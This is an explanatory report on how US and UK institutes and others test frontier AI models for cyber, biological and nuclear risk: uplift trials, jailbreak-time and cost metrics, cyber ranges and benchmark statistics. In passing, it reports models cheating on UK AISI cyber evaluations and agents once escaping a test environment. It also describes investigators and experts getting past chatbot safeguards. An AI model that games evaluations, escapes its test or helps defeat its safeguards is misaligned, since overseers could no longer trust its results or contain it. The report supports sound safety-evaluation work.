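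The partnerships also make the Energy Department a customer of companies whose models it tests. Anthropic hopes to expand its work with the department, and lists the nuclear classifier among the projects they have done together. Working with a model every day should make a laboratory's testers better at their job, but it could also make the laboratory reluctant to embarrass a supplier. There is no public sign that such reluctance has affected a test, though outsiders would have trouble noticing because the results are secret.

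Edmon Begoli, the founding director of an AI security research centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has also raised misalignment. He told reporters in April 2024 that he feared a system so widespread that nobody could fully delete it. It would not want to kill people, he said, but "it can hurt us because it's misaligned". The Washington Times (2024) reported that he also worried about the openings such a system would give hackers, so his concerns covered both misalignment and security.

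### Agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

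Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it could answer if its safeguards later failed. A version that doesn't refuse gives them a much better idea of the danger if someone gets past the safeguards or steals the model. Testers can then examine the ordinary version to see how hard its safeguards are to get past. Without this second test, they would exaggerate the danger from the version the public gets.

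Some results reach the developer quickly. OpenAI says, in an account summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, that CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user, and built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. OpenAI also says that UK AISI, working on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to change the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. CyberScoop describes the agent testing as an extension of earlier work on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

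These cases are the best public evidence that experts find what automated tests miss. CAISI's attack depended on knowing both ordinary software flaws and the weaknesses of AI agents, and a fixed list of questions is unlikely to turn up a new combination of the two. OpenAI also helped the testers, including by giving them real-time signals from its classifiers. However, the public knows about these successes because OpenAI chose to describe them. A developer that provides its model voluntarily has little reason to publicise a test that went badly if the problems remain unfixed.

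### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In the second half of 2026 they together tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, by 27 July. Anyone could then download and modify the model, and no government could recall it. The institutes published their findings on 23 July and updated them on 12 August.

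The exercise covered only cyber attacks. One part was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and the model tries to turn each into a working attack. The other part was The Last Ones, a mock company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the most capable models on both.

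| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into an attack that runs any code the attacker likes | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 run in 10 | 6 and 7 runs in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June, which reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares the models' capabilities and doesn't show how hard the public versions are to misuse.

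For a threat model, the last row matters more than the average because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If the true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one complete attack. But the rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The mock network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately included.

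Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The assessment is still much easier to check than anything published about nuclear testing, because readers can see the number of runs, the failures and the models used for comparison. CAISI rarely publishes assessments of leading American models in this detail. Nearly all the assessed models named in NIST's list of the centre's releases since the start of 2025 are Chinese.

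### Measuring safeguards in hours and dollars

UK AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but for biological misuse the time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. UK government officials presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

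In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies reports that the time needed to get past a model's safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Within a single model, getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, but getting help with other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to get past than closed ones. Among the models tested, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which suggests that developers can't rely on models becoming safer as they become more capable. Davies credits the gains to engineering work on the safeguards.

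Independent testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes a skilled safecracker with certain tools would need to open them. But unlike a method for opening a single safe, a jailbreak posted online can work for everybody until the developer blocks it. Seven hours is therefore the time the first attacker needs, and later attackers may need almost none. The figure also depends on who is attacking. UK AISI's experts sometimes have inside access that a criminal would lack, so a criminal might take longer, but far more people are trying outside the institute.

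*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from an AI model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Across four leading models tested in July 2026, the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so a strong safeguard on one model does little for the public if a rival of similar ability is cheap to break.

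In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, tested whether chatbots' answers would help an attacker, which hours and dollars don't measure. Its investigators covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks on people or the electricity grid. All four produced a feasible plan within 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Safeguards activated every time, but the investigators got past them with common methods. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

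### What outsiders cannot check

The GAO test was unusually open for its kind, but it still leaves a lot out. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators assigned the platforms to scenarios at random, tested each one once and did not disclose which produced which result. A single run can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but argued that AI had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That saving is an estimate, because no comparison group attempted the same plans with a search engine.

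Outsiders usually learn even less about classified tests. Suppose the NNSA announced that its specialists had obtained three dangerous answers from a model. Three out of 30 attempts would be far more worrying than three out of 30,000, and neither would mean much if a university library held the same information. To judge the result, a reader would need to know how many attempts the specialists made, how many failed and what people could do without the model. The NNSA has good reasons to keep the answers secret, but it could probably publish some of those totals without helping anyone build a bomb. A finding of no danger is also hard to interpret without them, since it could mean that the model was harmless or that the testers had too little time.

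Classified tests can still be checked independently. In August 2026 the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework centres on a classified cyber benchmark, which raises the same difficulty. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure premises and technical staff and take no money from the developers. These centres could check the nuclear tests in the same way, although their findings would also be secret and the public would have to take them on trust.

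## Trials that measure how much AI helps a person do harm

The GAO's test of chatbots had no comparison group. An uplift trial adds one, much as a drug trial does, to measure how much AI improves people's performance at a harmful task.

Researchers first choose a harmless stand-in for a step in a threat model. They then assign volunteers at random to two groups. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use AI. Random assignment tends to spread people who are already better with computers evenly between the groups, whereas more of them might join the AI group if volunteers chose for themselves. The group without AI needs the internet because a real attacker without AI would still have search engines and instructional videos.

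Graders shouldn't know which group the work came from, because a grader who expects AI to help might unintentionally score the AI group more generously. The volunteers always know whether they have a chatbot, so the grading is usually the only part researchers can keep blind.

The result, called uplift, is the difference between the groups' success rates. If 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Saying only that AI made people twice as likely to succeed doesn't show the size of the uplift, because a rise from 1% to 2% is also a doubling.

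### Why a small trial settles little

Suppose that each group has 60 people, and that 6 succeed without AI and 12 succeed with it (invented numbers). The difference is 10 points, but it depends partly on who happened to land in which group. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance would shift the difference if researchers repeated the trial:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 60 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

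A 95% interval, the usual way to show this uncertainty, extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

10 ± 1.96 × 6.5, or about −3 to 23 points

At the bottom of this range, AI slightly hinders people, and at the top it more than triples their chance of success, from 10% to 33%. An official deciding whether to restrict the model would want opposite decisions in these two cases, but the trial's results are consistent with both. The researchers would have to report "no statistically significant difference", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that AI makes no difference.

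Even if the true rates were 10% and 20%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 people in each group. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many volunteers. Larger trials are expensive when each volunteer needs a laboratory bench for several weeks.

### From written plans to laboratory work

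The first trials tested planning on paper. In an exercise that RAND published in January 2024, small teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. That July, Los Alamos National Laboratory noted that other early tests, with GPT-4, had shown "a mild uplift" in finding information about biological threats.

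People may be able to write down every step of a laboratory procedure and still fail to carry it out with real samples, as OpenAI (2024) pointed out when it announced its study with Los Alamos. The partners planned to have both experts and novices do laboratory work while talking to GPT-4o and showing it their equipment through a camera.

The results came out 17 months later, in December 2025, and the study had become much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never done such work, and no experts. The team had also dropped voice and video, because volunteers found them distracting and the model's instructions repeatedly called for pressing a red button on machines that had none. Instead, five participants used the internet and o1, an OpenAI model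 that works through a problem before answering, while the other five used only the internet.

The three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three people in the AI group and one in the internet group finished on their first attempt. After a second attempt, four in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished. The team had defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, and by that measure three people in the AI group and two in the internet group succeeded.

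Even the first-attempt result could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any real difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results, and say only that its findings are "consistent with" uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had been less careful that July, stating that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Ten people are too few to establish that AI made anyone more successful, but they can show where its help fails, as the missing red button did.

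Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should stop testing for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI system and where they go wrong. This could help developers design safeguards. For example, they suggest that a model might refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. But an agency deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know how large the uplift is, which can't be determined from a description.

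### The largest laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial with about 15 times as many people. It was not a government project. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, though national security experts were among those who advised on the design. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

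The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers blocked the internet group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

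The team took unusual care to prevent bias. An independent statistician assigned volunteers to the two groups using NIST's public source of random numbers. Volunteers worked under code names, and graders received samples from both groups mixed together. The team also registered its main question in advance, which was how many people in each group would complete all three central tasks. It lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had been in which group.

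| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main question. But only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the true effect could be anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be so hard that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, the same problem as in the invented example.

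The cell-growing task gives weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among people who attended regularly, the figure drops to 2.5%. However, leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups unequal, for example if frustrated volunteers quit one group more often than the other. The team also tested only for differences in AI's favour, which makes the cut-off easier to reach, and didn't adjust for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a borderline result by chance.

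To measure partial progress, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

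Together, the results make it unlikely that the AI models of mid-2025 could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist in eight weeks. They don't rule out that the models could double novices' success rate, which would be a large effect.

The volunteers' behaviour suggests why AI did not help them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the novices didn't know enough to notice. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it was less helpful, and the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

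### Larger effects on written tasks

Trials that need no laboratory have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio report that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The novices with AI also beat specialists on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison.

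Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each. With only ten people answering the written questions, one unusually good researcher could noticeably raise the average, even if the group produced many answers. The fourfold difference is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the exact figure may not hold for other novices.

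UK AISI has reported a similar effect on written work in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Transformer covers in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. That could be a rise from 1% to 5% or from 18% to 90%, and the implications for public safety would be very different.

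According to Transformer, the institute also found in internal studies that novices with access to AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning hands-on work with real samples. But their success is evidence of uplift only if fewer people succeed without AI. In the Active Site trial, five people completed the central tasks without it.

The British and American results don't have to conflict. AI seems to help novices a great deal with finding and organising information and much less with hands-on work, so a study that tests only written procedures will show more uplift than one that also has participants carry them out.

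In cyber attacks there may be no such gap, since much of the work happens at a keyboard. The weak results in biology are therefore not a reason to worry less about hacking. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute planned to compare how well people with limited skills complete hacking tasks with AI and with only the internet. For crime, it planned to use long tasks and have specialists write the marking scheme. The agenda gives no results for either.

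### The American draft guidance on uplift

The US government has begun writing common guidance for this kind of study. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft, numbered SP 2400-801, on 24 November. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 and may change its recommendations in response.

The trials so far differ on several points that a common practice would have to settle, including whether to help volunteers who get stuck. Los Alamos helped them, which let it observe people attempting the later steps but made its success rates hard to interpret. Active Site gave no help, so its success rates are closer to what people could do without such help, but few volunteers got far enough to be compared on the hardest tasks.

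Researchers also disagree about how many volunteers are enough. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the number on how persistent the attacker is. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on AI after a failure, they would put about 100 people in the AI group, so as to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But with a true success rate of 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of containing even one success:

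1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Such a trial might reveal that success is possible, but it couldn't measure how much AI had contributed.

The comparison group is also becoming a problem. Active Site had to block AI summaries to give this group an internet without AI, and four of its 76 members still admitted to using AI tools occasionally. An attacker would have no reason to avoid these tools. Attackers can also download open-weight models such as Kimi K3, so researchers may need to compare a new model with the best of these to find out how much danger it adds. That difference would usually be smaller than the one between AI and no AI, so detecting it would take more volunteers.

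### Who the volunteers stand for

A stand-in task can make an attack look easier or harder than it is. Active Site gave its volunteers an equipped laboratory and treated each task separately, so nobody had to buy materials without attracting attention or join the steps into one project. On the other hand, the volunteers couldn't study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could carry on for a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

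The models tested in these trials are usually out of date by the time the results appear. When Active Site's trial began in June 2025, its volunteers were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had published its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every new model. They propose running one or a few large trials to find out where AI helps people, then building automated tests of those points to run on every later model. This would be much faster, but the tests would cover only the points where older models helped, and a newer model might help elsewhere.

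Most of the trials also study novices, while some threat models involve an attacker with training. A trained biologist is more likely to notice when a model gives a wrong answer and to know what to ask next, so AI could help an expert more than a beginner. It could also help less, if the expert already knows most of what the model could tell them. A trial with experts would need a task that most of them would fail without AI, because if nearly all of them succeeded anyway, the trial could not measure uplift.

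An average can also hide a large effect on the few people who matter most. If AI enabled one person in a hundred to succeed and did nothing for the rest, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would have about a 46% chance of including no such person. These trials recruit volunteers, and recruiters cannot know whether a real attacker would resemble them.

These trials assume that a person wants to do harm and that AI might help. Romero-Severson and colleagues state this explicitly, writing that an AI capability "only becomes risky through the intentions and actions of an actor". That assumption fits misuse but leaves out AI systems that cause harm nobody intended. Researchers could randomly assign people to supervise such a system with different tools, but that would measure how well people can control it.

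The assumption is becoming less useful even for misuse, because AI agents can now do much of the work themselves, as Kimi K3 did when it completed the mock network attack. If a criminal only has to choose a target and start the agent, a trial that compares skilled and unskilled criminals may find little difference between them. Testers can then learn more by measuring what the agent can do alone.

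## Automated tests of cyber capability and the thresholds built on them

Institutes have measured what AI agents can do alone more thoroughly in hacking than in any other dangerous field, mainly because a computer can grade the result. The usual format is a capture-the-flag task, in which the tester hides a string of characters (the flag) where only a successful attacker could read it. The model attacks the system with ordinary hacking tools, and a short program checks whether it submits the right string. The tester needs no volunteers, laboratory or expert judge, and can repeat the task on every new model. Hacking tests also rely less on harmless stand-ins than biology tests do, because testers can legally attack computers they own, and doing so is harmless as long as the agents stay inside the test. UK AISI's agents got outside the test on one occasion in 2026.

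This kind of grading checks only the flag, so a model that finds a shortcut to it gets the same score as one that breaks in. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Somebody therefore still has to review the record of what the model did, and UK AISI has released a tool called Transect to help with this.

### From single tasks to whole networks

UK AISI has 96 "narrow" tasks, each testing a skill such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts those 70 by the experience a person would need to complete them.

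| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

By May 2026 the best models could solve nearly all the tasks at the lower levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 99% on practitioner tasks and 71.4% on expert ones, according to The Decoder.

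A model can solve single tasks without being able to plan an attack, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are mock networks where one break-in has to lead to the next. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the range that the British and American institutes later used on Kimi K3. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that this improvement came from a later version of the same model. Test results from an early version can therefore be out of date by the time customers get the finished one.

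Both ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, and neither had much protection. UK AISI planted no such path in its hardest range, Zero Energy. It spent five months working on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the practices defenders recommend, and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs.

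| Model | Successful runs | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

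UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The missing security team probably matters more, because a typical attack lasted 15 hours, which would give a real team a lot of time to notice it.

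Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a cyber security firm, tests whether AI models can find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "Elite". Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so either the sample is small or the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

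### How to read a time horizon off a curve

A success rate depends on the mix of tasks and stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them. A time horizon is a more general measure. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model may take much more or much less time than that.

To find the horizon, testers plot success against task length, fit a falling curve through the points and find the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen probability. For example, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours might be 1 / (1 + *t*/8). This curve is invented, but UK AISI fits one of the same family.

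| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This model has a time horizon of 2 hours at an 80% success rate and 8 hours at 50%, so a horizon quoted without its success rate could be misread by a factor of four.

UK AISI mostly uses an 80% success rate. By that standard, it put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. The revision raises the growth in a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Removing any single model from the data keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and UK AISI got a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures horizons in software engineering.

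Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. UK AISI couldn't say by how much, because its tasks weren't hard enough. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, its success rate doesn't fall to 80% within the data, so the horizon can only be guessed by extending the curve to longer tasks that nobody has built.

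The human times are also uncertain, because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Errors in these times affect the length of the horizon more than its growth, since every model takes the same tasks. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizon length, though it depends on how much computing the testers allow.

### What a bigger budget buys

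The 4.7-month figure comes from tests that stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A real attacker can use more tokens by trying again or letting one attempt run longer.

As with Kimi K3, a model that is unlikely to succeed on one attempt can be likely to succeed at least once over many. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the attempts are independent, but they may not be. If the model can always break into one network in ten and never into the other nine, its success rate is also 10%, but an attacker who makes 20 attempts on one network still has only a 10% chance. Most real cases probably lie in between, and testers can find out where only by running each task many times.

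Longer attempts help in a different way, because the model can explore and correct its mistakes. UK AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tests with far larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

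Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In UK AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds around 5 points. Although each further gain requires twice the budget, UK AISI's attempts at the 50 million limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

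Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, attempts costing $10 each succeed 1% of the time, those costing $40 succeed 20% of the time, and those costing $160 succeed 25% of the time. The costs per success are $1,000, $200 and $640. An attacker would choose the $40 attempts, so a tester who stopped at $10 would make the attack look five times as expensive as it is.

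Token limits also change the measured time horizon, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model that UK AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. At that steeper rate, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become about 2.9 months. The public figure for the speed of progress therefore depends partly on an old decision about how many tokens to allow per test.

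Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. UK AISI thinks it helps most where an agent can check its own work, and hacking is a clear example because an attack either succeeds or fails.

### American assessments of Chinese models

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The cyber benchmark uses 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's score at 32% from a subset of the challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini also scored 32%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

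To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a pupil with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

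CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, including two that developers could not have trained on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The difference therefore probably comes from the choice of tests, which is a good argument for governments to keep some of their own tests secret.

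UK AISI, which looked only at cyber, got a different answer for the same model, and found that the size of the lag depended on the tasks. On narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4 matched a model five months older, but on The Last Ones it made less progress than a model seven months older.

CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on 16 June and 14 August 2026. UK AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on narrow tasks and just under seven months behind on the cyber ranges. In 2025, the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind.

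The interest in rivals affects what CAISI measures. In November 2025 it concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best model yet from a Chinese developer but still trailed the leading American models, and it noted a growing number of capable Chinese companies. Its later assessments had similar main findings. The DeepSeek assessment gives all five fields equal weight, so mathematics counts for as much as hacking. It also compares prices, and finds DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

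These are sensible measures of who is winning a commercial race, but a hospital's safety depends on whether a model can break into its network, regardless of how other models score. If breaking into a typical hospital took a score of 900 on CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4, at 800, would usually fail. A successor at 950 would be dangerous, even if American models had reached 1,500 by then and the official lag had grown.

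UK AISI measures the same lag to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. If a gap of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear in the first half of 2027. UK AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the latest jumps in capability.

Low prices also matter to attackers, who can make more attempts for the same money. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so the price of one Opus run would cover about 71 DeepSeek runs.

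### Guidance on benchmarks and statistics

NIST has started to write voluntary guidance for tests like these. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers three stages of testing: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

In February, NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark tests. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that the report distinguishes two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

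Suppose that a model always solves 7 of a benchmark's 10 tasks and never solves the other 3 (invented numbers). Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, and running the test a thousand times would give 70% every time. But if the 10 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the standard error for the wider population is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145, or 14.5 points

The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 98%. Narrowing it requires more tasks, not more runs of the same tasks, and hard cyber tasks are expensive to build.

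Zero Energy is an extreme example. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on that network 12 times in a row. If it failed one time in five, the chance of that would be only 7%, so the result is good evidence about that network. It is much weaker evidence about well-protected company networks in general, because it covers only one of them.

NIST recommends a family of statistical methods called generalized linear mixed models for generalized accuracy. These methods estimate each AI model's ability and how much the tasks vary in difficulty, much as CAISI's exam method does. NIST finds they can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if testers set them up correctly.

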